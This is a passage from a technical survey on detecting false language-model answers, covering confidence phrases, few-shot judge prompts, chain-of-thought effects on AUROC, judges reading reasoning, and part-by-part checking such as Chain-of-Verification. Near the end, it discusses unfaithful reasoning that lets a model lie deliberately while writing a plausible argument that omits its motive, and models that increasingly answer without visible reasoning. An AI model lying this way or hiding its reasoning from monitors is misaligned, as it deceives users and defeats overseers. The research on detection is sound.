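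For four models without reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, confidence phrases predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The probability that the model gave to its chosen option mostly predicted the two about equally well. It also predicted correctness better than the other measures, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for phrases and 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers.

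Stated confidence could produce this gap even if it were just a noisy estimate of correctness, because if a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option's probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is fairly good evidence that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of correctness, as long as the option's probability captures most of the model's evidence about its answer.

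In four reasoning models, too, confidence phrases predicted the model's decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 pairings of model and question set. But the phrases beat the option's probability at detecting false answers in four of the seven pairings where both were available. Single-token probabilities may be less informative for these models because much of their uncertainty appears earlier, in the chain of thought. Stated confidence is therefore still useful for reasoning models, as Del and colleagues' results also suggest, but it will tend to miss the false answers a model is most inclined to give.

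Kumaran didn't test P(True). The token probabilities in the experiment belonged to the answer itself and not to a later verdict on it.

### What examples add to a judge prompt

Examples can make replies easier to read by showing the model what format to use. Without them, a model that hasn't had assistant training may respond to a judge prompt with a paragraph instead of a single letter. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) used examples in its confidence prompts to get different models to reply in the same format. Current assistant models usually follow a plain instruction, so examples should help them less with formatting.

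Examples can also clarify what counts as true, such as whether a judge should accept "1998" when the full answer is 1 October 1998. In one of their handwritten examples, Kadavath and colleagues ask for a celebrated civil rights leader and mark Martin Luther King as true, which shows that an answer can be true without being the only right one. In another, the model has to complete a sentence about shooting something that "went swish". They mark "gun" as false, which shows that a word isn't right just because it often follows "shot the". Examples like these could improve the ranking, because they change how the model judges some answers and not others.

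The mix of labels also suggests how often answers are true. If 18 of 20 examples are labelled true, a model that continues the pattern will lean towards "true" on the next case. And the examples suggest where to put the cutoff between true and false, especially when some are borderline. If every false answer in the prompt is absurd, the model has little reason to reject a false answer that is plausible.

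### Shifted verdicts, same ranking

Leaning towards one verdict can greatly reduce a judge's accuracy without affecting its AUROC. Suppose that a prompt with mostly true examples multiplies the odds of "true", P(True) / (1 − P(True)), by six for every answer, and that a prompt with mostly false examples divides them by six. The table shows the effect on six answers.

| Answer | P(True), balanced examples | Mostly true examples | Mostly false examples |
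|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| True | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| True | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| False | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| False | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| **Balanced accuracy, cutoff 0.5** | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **AUROC** | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With mostly true examples, the judge accepts everything, so its balanced accuracy is the same as guessing. The AUROC is the same in all three columns because the judge always ranks eight of the nine pairs of a true and a false answer correctly. The problem therefore doesn't show up in AUROC, and someone who reports only accuracy might conclude that the model can't judge answers at all.

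*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) found this pattern in a real model. GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, classified film reviews as positive or negative after seeing examples. Its AUROC stayed stable across different example prompts, typically above 0.95. Its F1 score, which measures the quality of the verdicts, varied much more and averaged barely 0.8. Judging sentiment is much easier than judging truth, but the same kind of shift can occur with any two labels.

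One remedy is to measure the lean and remove it. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) describes a method that keeps the examples but replaces the case to be judged with meaningless text such as "N/A". If the judge gives "N/A" a P(True) of 0.86, the odds are about six to one in favour of "true". Dividing every answer's odds by six would then turn the second column of numbers in the table back into the first. Testing a few labelled answers and moving the cutoff also corrects the lean.

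The shift is guaranteed to leave the AUROC unchanged only if it is the same for every answer. Many experiments draw new examples for each case, so the shift can vary between cases. In the table, the true answer at 0.70 ranks above the false one at 0.40 when both get balanced examples. But if the false answer happens to get mostly true examples, it scores 0.80 and ranks above the true one. Using the same examples for every case avoids this noise.

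Choosing the examples most similar to each case could cause the same problem, though it might also give the model more relevant information. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) tests calibration methods with both random and similar examples on recent models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Number, order, balance and correctness

Most experiments that vary the examples use tasks like classifying reviews or sorting questions by type, and many use models from before 2023. They show what can go wrong, but the effects could be much larger or smaller when a current model judges whether an answer is true.

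Kadavath and colleagues found that more examples mostly help calibration, which is the most direct evidence on how many examples to put in a judge prompt. More examples may also make the prompt more stable, since the survey on limited labelled data reports that longer prompts with more examples are less sensitive to the order of the examples.

**Order.** Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so researchers try only a few. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) tested nine mixes of positive and negative film reviews, with eight examples in each prompt and twelve random orders per mix. Correcting for the model's lean toward one answer raised accuracy in most cases, but accuracy still depended on the order. Reordering also can't always fix a bad set of examples. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) tested 30 random sets of four examples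 on a question-sorting task. For nine of them, even the best order did worse than random examples.

Finding the best order for the examples usually takes labelled answers. *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* (2024) instead compares orders by how closely the model's predicted labels for unlabelled cases match the expected share of each label. Using this method to detect false answers would require knowing roughly what share of the answers is false.

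Randomly chosen examples contain few false answers if the model is good. When 95% of a model's answers are right, a set of 20 random examples includes one false answer on average, and 36% of such sets include none, so the judge sees only answers marked true. Researchers often balance the examples. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) put two true and two false statements before each statement that a model had to label.

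Balanced examples can bias a judge in the other direction, by suggesting that half of all answers are false. If a judge assumed this rate when 95% of answers are true, its odds of "true" would be 19 times too low, and a P(True) of 0.30 should be 0.89. The safest option is probably to use balanced examples and choose the cutoff separately, because the model then sees both labels and the cutoff doesn't have to be 0.5.

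A false answer is a good example for a judge as long as it is labelled "false". A wrong label, such as "true" on that same answer, teaches the judge the wrong standard.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B five worked multiple-choice questions, without labels marking the answers as right or wrong. The answers were either all correct or two correct followed by three wrong. Probes then classified a right and a wrong answer to a new question. Both sets of examples improved the probes' results over no examples, by almost the same amount. But the probes read activations from a middle layer, while the model's own verdict comes at the end, so the result doesn't show that a model judging answers would do equally well with wrong examples, let alone with wrong labels.

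### Examples that make answers more truthful

Papers on truthfulness also use "few-shot prompting" to mean showing the model example questions with truthful answers, then having it answer a new question. The model doesn't judge or score any answers in this setup.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this as a baseline in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method trains probes to find parts of the network whose activations differ between true and false answers, then shifts those activations in the direction associated with true answers while the model writes. The table shows how LLaMA 7B did on TruthfulQA when each method could use 5% of the questions, about 41, as examples or training data. The second column is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment".

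| Method | True answers (%) | True × informative (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Shifted activations | 49.1 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Both | 53.5 | 51.4 | 32.5 |

Few-shot prompting produced about as many true answers as shifting the activations, but about 100% of its answers were informative, compared with 89% for shifted activations (the second column divided by the first). Few-shot prompting was therefore the stronger method on its own, although combining the two worked best.

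Few-shot prompting reduced the number of false answers from 684 to 505 in every 1,000, but it did not identify which answers were still false. The result is therefore not comparable with the 84.4% accuracy of Li and colleagues' best probe, which classified given answers as true or false. Producing a true answer is usually harder than recognising one. A fair comparison would use a few-shot judge prompt to classify the same answers as the probe.

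The comparison suggests that many of the model's original errors weren't due to ignorance. If 41 examples are enough to get a true answer, the model probably had the information already. Such errors are neither honest mistakes nor lies, because the model had a better answer and nothing pushed it towards the false one. But since TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, the model may simply learn from its examples that the popular answer is usually wrong, which would help much less on ordinary questions.

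A prompt for truthful answers can lower the AUROC of a detector that runs after it, just as switching to a better model can, because it removes the errors that were easiest to catch. Examples of honest answers also don't necessarily make a model a better judge. In Anthropic's lie-detection experiments, a 128-example honesty prompt left the AUROC at 0.82.

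## Chain-of-thought: reasoning before the answer and before the verdict

A judge that has to reply with one letter has no room to work anything out. Chain-of-thought prompting gives it that room, but papers use the name for three different set-ups. Suppose someone asks a model whether 1900 was a leap year, and it says yes. The answer is false, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Reasoning could come in at any of these points:

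- The subject model reasons before it answers. It writes that 1900 is divisible by 4, so the answer is yes, and a detector then scores that answer.
- The judge reasons before its verdict. It sees only the question and the "yes", works through the rule itself and concludes that the answer is false.
- The judge reads the subject model's reasoning. It sees the step about dividing by 4 and can notice that the rule for centuries is missing.

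A system can use more than one of these at once, but they affect detection in different ways.

### When the subject model reasons before it answers

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, had models answer multiple-choice questions either directly or after up to 512 tokens of reasoning. They used the probability of the chosen option's letter to detect false answers. The table shows results for an ordinary assistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

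| Model | Questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoned | AUROC, direct | AUROC, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.798 | 0.747 |
| | MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | ARC-Challenge (science) | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 0.731 | 0.683 |
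| | MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

With reasoning, accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every row, but users can still end up with fewer unflagged false answers. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Llama gives about 192 false answers when it answers directly and 84 when it reasons first. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector flags 10% of true answers, it catches about 46% of the false answers given directly and 39% of those given after reasoning. That leaves 103 false answers unflagged without reasoning and 51 with it.

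### Why a wrong answer gets a high probability

Suppose that half of the reasoning a model might write about Saudi Arabia's capital leads to Riyadh and half leads to Jeddah. If it answers directly, it might give each city a probability of about 50%. If it reasons first, it may write that Jeddah is the main commercial centre and therefore the capital. The probability of "Jeddah" as the final answer is then perhaps 99%, because it follows from the text the model has just written. In general,

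P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write before answering. A detector that uses the probability of the final answer sees only the last factor, and only for the reasoning the model happened to write. In the example, the entropy of the answer is 0.69 nats before the reasoning and 0.06 after it. Most of the uncertainty is now in which reasoning the model writes, so a detector has to sample several chains of thought to measure it.

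Cheng and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On MMLU, reasoning cut the entropy over the answer options by more than half for Llama and by 87% for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model became more certain than Llama, although it made more mistakes. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) also found that models were more confident when they reasoned first, whether right or wrong, and that the increase was larger for wrong answers.

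Models that answer questions about images show the same effect. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a model repeatedly reason through and answer 200 maths questions with pictures, while it could still see its earlier attempts. After one round, the probability the model gave its answer rose to almost 1, but its accuracy didn't improve. This can happen even when the answer doesn't appear word for word in the reasoning, as long as the reasoning leads towards it.

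If the uncertainty moves into the reasoning, a detector could measure it there. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested this on image-and-text models that reason before they answer. The entropy of the reasoning detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.786, and the length of the reasoning alone reached 0.776. The entropy of the final answer did worse than chance.

### Which detectors lose most

Cheng and colleagues' main experiment covered eight detectors, four models, three sets of factual questions, one set of news summaries, three prompts that ask for reasoning, and two ways of marking answers right or wrong. AUROC was lower with reasoning in 440 of the resulting 768 comparisons (57%).

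Counting falls treats a loss of 0.1 points the same as a loss of 10 points. It also counts some evidence almost twice, because the sharpness detector adjusts token probabilities using the model's activations, and its AUROC is usually within half a point of the AUROC for plain token probabilities.

The next table gives average changes calculated from the AUROCs that Cheng and colleagues published. The changes are in points (hundredths of AUROC) and cover the factual questions, for the three models on which they report stated confidence. Each average covers 18 comparisons. EigenScore uses the model's activations to measure how much several sampled answers differ. The last column counts the falls in AUROC across all the models and tasks reported for each detector.

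| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | Comparisons with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −7.6 | −6.5 | +2.5 | 42 of 54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | −5.1 | +0.9 | −5.1 | 68 of 96 |
| Token probabilities | −1.3 | −1.2 | +2.3 | 64 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | +2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 | 56 of 96 |
| EigenScore | −0.9 | +0.9 | +5.6 | 48 of 96 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning does most harm to self-evaluation, in which they include stated confidence and SelfCheckGPT's prompt. The averages over the three models support this, with stated confidence losing 3.8 points and SelfCheckGPT's prompt losing 3.1, while the other three detectors changed by between −0.5 and +1.9. But each of the two improved on one model, and SelfCheckGPT's prompt fell only as often as sharpness, which doesn't involve self-evaluation. Calling the prompt self-evaluation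 is also odd, since it has the model judge whether one text supports another, not report whether it believes its own answer.

One of their examples shows how stated confidence can mislead. A model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to reason first, it claimed to rely on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, which it hadn't consulted, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Sampling still gave a hint of the problem, because 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another named the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

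Two features of the experiment make small changes hard to interpret. First, reasoning affected the marking as well as the answers. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 37% when a program looked for matching text, but from 40% to 77% when it compared meanings. Some of the extra answers marked correct are probably long replies that the program misjudged. Second, no AUROC in the results is below 0.5, even where a detector's correlation with correctness changes sign. The researchers seem to have reversed the scores of any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round, which a user without labelled answers couldn't do. For the many detectors that scored between 0.50 and 0.55, a rise or fall may therefore mean little.

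### Harder errors or a weaker signal

Reasoning, like a switch to a better model, can lower AUROC just by removing the errors that were easiest to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 careless errors, on which a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, and 100 errors from misconceptions, on which it has 0.70. Its overall AUROC is 0.80. If reasoning corrects 80 of the careless errors and 20 of the misconceptions, the AUROC falls to

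0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.74

although the detector works as well as it did on each kind. A loss of six points is larger than the one Llama had on MMLU, where reasoning removed more than half of the errors. Cheng and colleagues' comparison therefore can't show on its own that reasoning hides errors.

A cleaner test would use only questions that the model gets right both with and without reasoning, or wrong both ways. Althoubi's experiment on Qwen3 comes close. Even on problems that the model repeatedly got wrong in both modes, its wrong answers matched each other more often when it reasoned. This result concerns agreement, not token probabilities, but it suggests that reasoning changes the signal from errors that it doesn't correct.

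*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compares assistant and reasoning models with the same architecture and size. Reasoning improved precision, the share of the output that was correct, by 78.2% and lowered AUROC by 23.3%. In a statistical analysis, higher precision accounted for all of the reasoning models' improvement in calibration. The paper describes the drop in AUROC as a separate side effect of reasoning, but the analysis doesn't explain that drop, and the remaining errors may simply have been harder to detect.

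Reasoning before the answer may not hurt a detector that is trained on reasoned answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested six subjects, with and without reasoning, and trained a separate classifier for each case. Prompting for reasoning changed the model's answers in 24 of the 30 pairings of model and subject. With reasoning, AUROC rose in 18 of these and fell in 6. On trivia, it rose from 0.824 to 0.995 for Mistral 7B but fell from 0.805 to 0.698 for Llama 3.1 8B.

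Llama accounted for three of the six falls, and also for several of Cheng and colleagues' clearest losses. Some of the test sets contained only a few dozen answers, so individual results are uncertain. Still, the overall rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning removes the signal altogether. The classifiers also relied on different neurons after reasoning, so a probe trained on direct answers may need retraining for reasoned ones.

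Both effects probably contribute to the loss. Token probabilities rise because of how models write, and higher accuracy removes easy errors. None of these studies measures how much of the loss comes from each effect.

### When the judge reasons before its verdict

Reasoning should help a judge more with checking steps than with recalling facts. A judge can check a calculation by redoing it, and writing out the steps makes that easier. In the bike-trip problem from the original self-consistency paper, a judge that subtracts both distances from 60 miles will get 25 and reject the answer 40. But if a judge has never learned when Toyota began selling cars in the United States, reasoning won't supply the year, though it may bring up related facts that make some years less plausible.

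Comparisons of the same models with reasoning switched on and off show that judges do better with it on. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning made judges significantly more accurate, especially in subjects that require a lot of reasoning. Larger models had less to gain because their immediate verdicts were already better. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning raised the average score on a multilingual test of judges from 75.6 to 84.5. The reasoning judge was also more consistent when researchers made replies wordier (83.5%, against 73.9% without reasoning).

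In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges also became less consistent when researchers told them to give a verdict without an explanation. But in much of this work, judges choose the better of two replies. A judge can do that without knowing whether either reply is true, and it can be consistently wrong.

### Reasoning judges and strict cutoffs

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested judges on single answers. The judge sees a question, a text and an answer, and decides whether the text supports the answer. This takes reading and sometimes arithmetic, but not recall. After any reasoning, the researchers wrote the start of the judge's verdict and measured the probabilities it gave to "PASS" and "FAIL". To test reasoning models without reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section.

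Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but it often made judges worse when they could flag no more than 1% of true answers. Lynx 8B, a version of Llama 3 trained for this task, had a higher AUROC with reasoning but caught more unsupported answers without it under the 1% limit.

The reason is that verdicts after reasoning have probabilities close to 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured what the verdict would have been. They did the same for a related task, in which a judge decides whether a text is safe. In one case, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the judge reasoned. Averaged over many false alarms, the probability rose steadily in both tasks. The rise can't be due to a change in which texts are misjudged, because each measurement follows the same text through the reasoning.

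Lynx with reasoning caught 83% of unsupported answers at the usual cutoff of 0.5, but it also flagged 17% of supported ones. At a cutoff that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught 35%. If 20 of 1,000 answers were false, it would catch about 17 of them at the first cutoff, with about 170 false alarms, and about 7 at the second, with about 10 false alarms.

Reasoning didn't always hurt detection at strict cutoffs. On questions about Covid-19 research, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at 1% false alarms with reasoning, and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%. Over the whole test, the average usually matched or beat the better mode, and it takes little more compute than the reasoning judge alone because the direct verdict is short.

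Asking the judge to state its confidence, instead of measuring token probabilities, worked badly at strict cutoffs. For QwQ-32B on the safety task, stated confidence caught 15.5% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% for token probabilities. On several test sets, stated confidence caught none. The two scores ranked texts similarly overall, but stated confidence has so few distinct values that a cutoff may not be able to separate the most suspect 1% of texts from the rest.

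### Claims in five languages

Reasoning gave no advantage in one test of recall. In *Multilingual Fact-Checking using LLMs*, Singhal, Law and colleagues (2024) had five models judge claims that human fact-checkers had already rated. The test used 500 claims in each of five languages (Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Tamil), half of them true. The models had no documents to consult.

The researchers compared a plain request for a verdict, an instruction to reason step by step in English, and cross-lingual prompting. In cross-lingual prompting, the model first writes about whether the claim is true, and a second prompt uses this text to get a verdict. They tested each version with a single run and with a majority vote over three runs.

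Replies that reached no verdict counted as wrong. The table gives average accuracy over models and languages, calculated from the published counts, first including those replies and then leaving them out.

| Prompt | Samples | Right, of all claims | Right, of definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| Plain | 3 | 53.1% | 60.7% |
| Step by step in English | 1 | 47.3% | 57.2% |
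| Step by step in English | 3 | 47.6% | 58.9% |
| Cross-lingual | 1 | 50.3% | 58.2% |
| Cross-lingual | 3 | 47.3% | 57.6% |

The plain prompt with three samples did best on both measures. About half of the drop from step-by-step reasoning came from replies without a verdict. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning lowered accuracy from 50% to 41% and nearly doubled the number of inconclusive replies, from 74 to 146 per language. Among its definite verdicts, accuracy fell only from 59% to 57%. Frequent inconclusive replies may be reasonable, and a detector could give those claims a middling score instead of counting them as errors.

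The best prompt varied by model. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain prompt, and best with cross-lingual prompting, at 59%. All five models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to current judges. They show that asking a judge to reason doesn't reliably help when it lacks the facts, and that three verdicts from the plain prompt can be a better use of computation.

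### When the judge reads the subject model's reasoning

A judge that reads the chain of thought can find evidence that an answer may be false which the answer itself leaves out. The model may mention another answer and dismiss it, rely on a false premise or make an arithmetic slip. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, while the reference answer is 1957. The model's reasoning mentioned that some sources might give 1957 but settled on 1958 as the commonly accepted year.

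Tu and colleagues had ten models judge Qwen3-8B's answers with and without its reasoning. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning of their own. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 real search queries from Natural Questions correctly. The next table shows the shares of false answers caught and true answers accepted by four of the judges, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Reasoning shown | False answers caught | True answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
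|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 50% | 84% | 0.67 |
| | Yes | 14% | 96% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | No | 70% | 89% | 0.79 |
| | Yes | 71% | 83% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 55% | 91% | 0.73 |
| | Yes | 77% | 75% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 71% | 91% | 0.81 |
| | Yes | 92% | 56% | 0.74 |

Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues say that stronger judges can make better use of the reasoning, citing higher agreement with the correct labels, which rose from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude. But most of the answers were false, so a judge that rejects more answers, true and false alike, will agree with the labels more often. Claude rejected 44% of the true answers after reading the reasoning, and its balanced accuracy fell. Only DeepSeek's balanced accuracy improved, by less than three points. Since the judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, some of these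 changes may come from a shifted cutoff rather than a better or worse ranking of the answers.

On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, agreement with the labels was misleading in the opposite way. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when the prompt included the reasoning, because the model accepted almost every answer. It caught 18 of the 30 false answers without the reasoning and only 4 with it.

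Good writing can make a false answer more convincing. Every judge accepted more of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers when shown its reasoning. In another test, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. Putting the same statements at the end lowered it only to 39.2%. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), an earlier study of maths judges, predicted 70% of verdicts from simple features of the language, such as sequences of parts of speech.

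A model that judges its own answer in the same conversation also sees its own reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers this way. As a separate judge, it accepted 61.7% when it saw the reasoning and 53.7% when it didn't. The reasoning seems to matter more than whether the model is judging itself. Adding a short judge prompt at the end of a chain of thought, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' weighted votes, takes little compute, but a new conversation that shows only the question and the answer removes the influence of the reasoning.

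### What the reasoning can leave out

Any judge, however careful, can check only what the subject model writes. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects what led the model to its answer. A model can reach an answer in its internal layers and then write a plausible argument for it, and training for right answers does little to prevent this. The flaws in such an argument may be unrelated to the answer, which could be why strong judges rejected so many true answers.

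*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers commonsense and analytical problems, where reasoning often barely improves accuracy or even lowers it. Models that had learned to reason by training on another model's output relied heavily on the reasoning they wrote. Ordinary assistant models and other reasoning models often wrote reasoning to justify an answer they had already reached.

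In a common test of faithfulness, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, they may conclude that its reasoning is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the written steps played no part, because the hint may have affected the answer through those steps. They recommend also using tests that alter the reasoning and measure the effect. In the leap-year example, a researcher could change the step to say that 1900 isn't divisible by 4 and let the model finish. If it still answers yes, that step probably didn't determine the answer.

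Singh, Le and colleagues note in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* that models often answer complex questions correctly without showing any intermediate steps, which leaves no reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

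Unfaithful reasoning makes lies especially hard to catch this way. In the WiFi example, a model might write that the user wants to steal a password and that it will therefore choose a wrong option, which would reveal the lie. But it might also write a technical argument for the wrong option and never mention the user's purpose. The judge could then catch the false answer only by finding the error in that argument, as it would with an honest mistake.

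## Decomposed questioning: checking an answer part by part

A judge has to give a long answer a single verdict, but long answers are usually partly true and partly false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check ChatGPT-written biographies against Wikipedia. The average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Decomposed questioning checks each fact separately. It splits an existing answer, unlike least-to-most prompting, which splits a hard question into easier ones to get a better answer.

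### One short biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes: "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. She worked with Charles Babbage and died in Paris in 1852." In fact, she died in London. A check could go like this:

1. Split the text into claims with one fact each. This biography has five: the place and year of birth, the work with Babbage, and the place and year of death.
2. Make each claim stand alone. "She died in Paris" becomes "Ada Lovelace died in Paris", because a model that sees only the claim can't tell who "she" is.
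3. Turn each claim into a question that doesn't give away the answer, such as "Where did Ada Lovelace die?"
4. Answer each question in a new conversation that doesn't show the biography.
5. Compare each answer with its claim. "London" conflicts with "Paris".
6. Combine the verdicts into one score. The share of claims that conflict is 1 in 5, or 0.2.

If one prompt handles the first three steps, the whole check takes 11 prompts: one to write the questions, five to answer them and five to compare the answers.

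The answers in step 4 can come from the model's own knowledge or from an outside source such as Wikipedia. Only a check that uses the model's own knowledge is a pure prompting baseline. A check that uses an outside source may perform better simply because the source contains facts the model never learned. Of the methods below, Chain-of-Verification, cross-examination and question reconstruction use only the models' own knowledge, while FActScore normally uses an outside source.

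### Hiding the original text

If the biography is still in the prompt at step 4, the model may copy "Paris" from it, and the check will confirm the error. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect. In its method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions about the draft, answers them and revises the draft. Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, performed every step.

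The table shows the percentage of items in the final answers that were right. The lists came from questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" or from Wikipedia categories. An automatic checker with access to Wikipedia graded the biographies.

| Version | What the model sees while answering | People by birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
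| No check | – | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | All the questions | 36 | 21 | – |
| Factored | One question | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with a separate comparison step | One question | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped in all three tests, but separating the questions from one another made little further difference. On biographies, the biggest gain came from a separate prompt that compared each new answer with the draft, so step 5 deserves as much care as step 4.

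The final answers also lost some true items. On the birthplace questions, the two-step version cut false names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but true names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. If the revision only deleted names, it removed 77% of the false ones and 36% of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.71. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of true names relatively small, which understates it. Results were better for the biographies, where the averages imply that false facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and true ones only from 9.3 to 8.8.

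Llama answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly, although only about 17% of the names in its lists were right. Similarly, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. Recalling a person's birthplace is easier than listing people born in a city. Splitting helps when the smaller question is easier than the original. If the whole answer is "Jeddah", there is nothing to split, and the check amounts to asking again.

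It also can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering.

The wording of the questions matters too. Dhuliawala and colleagues got 22% precision on the category lists with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. They noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a fact in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong. Min and colleagues, however, found that asking whether a claim is true or false worked better than asking open questions. In one case, they checked the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect by asking "What is Samuel Oboh's job?", and the model answered "Vice President". Both are correct, but the check flagged the claim. Open questions reduce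 the model's tendency to agree, but can cause false alarms when a question has several right answers.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses one prompted model to cross-examine another. The examiner is given a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera", and writes questions for the examinee, the model that made the claim. In the Hera example, the examinee answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, which contradicts its own claim. The examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before it decides whether the claim is correct. One model can play both roles with different prompts.

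The researchers used up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets and took the majority verdict of three examinations per claim. Across three pairings of models, this method caught 71–84% of the wrong claims, and 79–88% of the claims it rejected were wrong. The 9–15% of examinations that reached no clear conclusion counted as rejections. The next table compares ChatGPT examining itself with asking it "Are you sure?" The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and error rates.

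| Question set | Claims that were wrong | Wrong claims caught: "Are you sure?" | Wrong claims caught: examination | True claims flagged: "Are you sure?" | True claims flagged: examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 25% | 76% | 1% | 3% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 18% | 81% | 1% | 4% |
| Natural Questions | 47% | 29% | 76% | 4% | 14% |
| PopQA | 54% | 36% | 84% | 12% | 15% |

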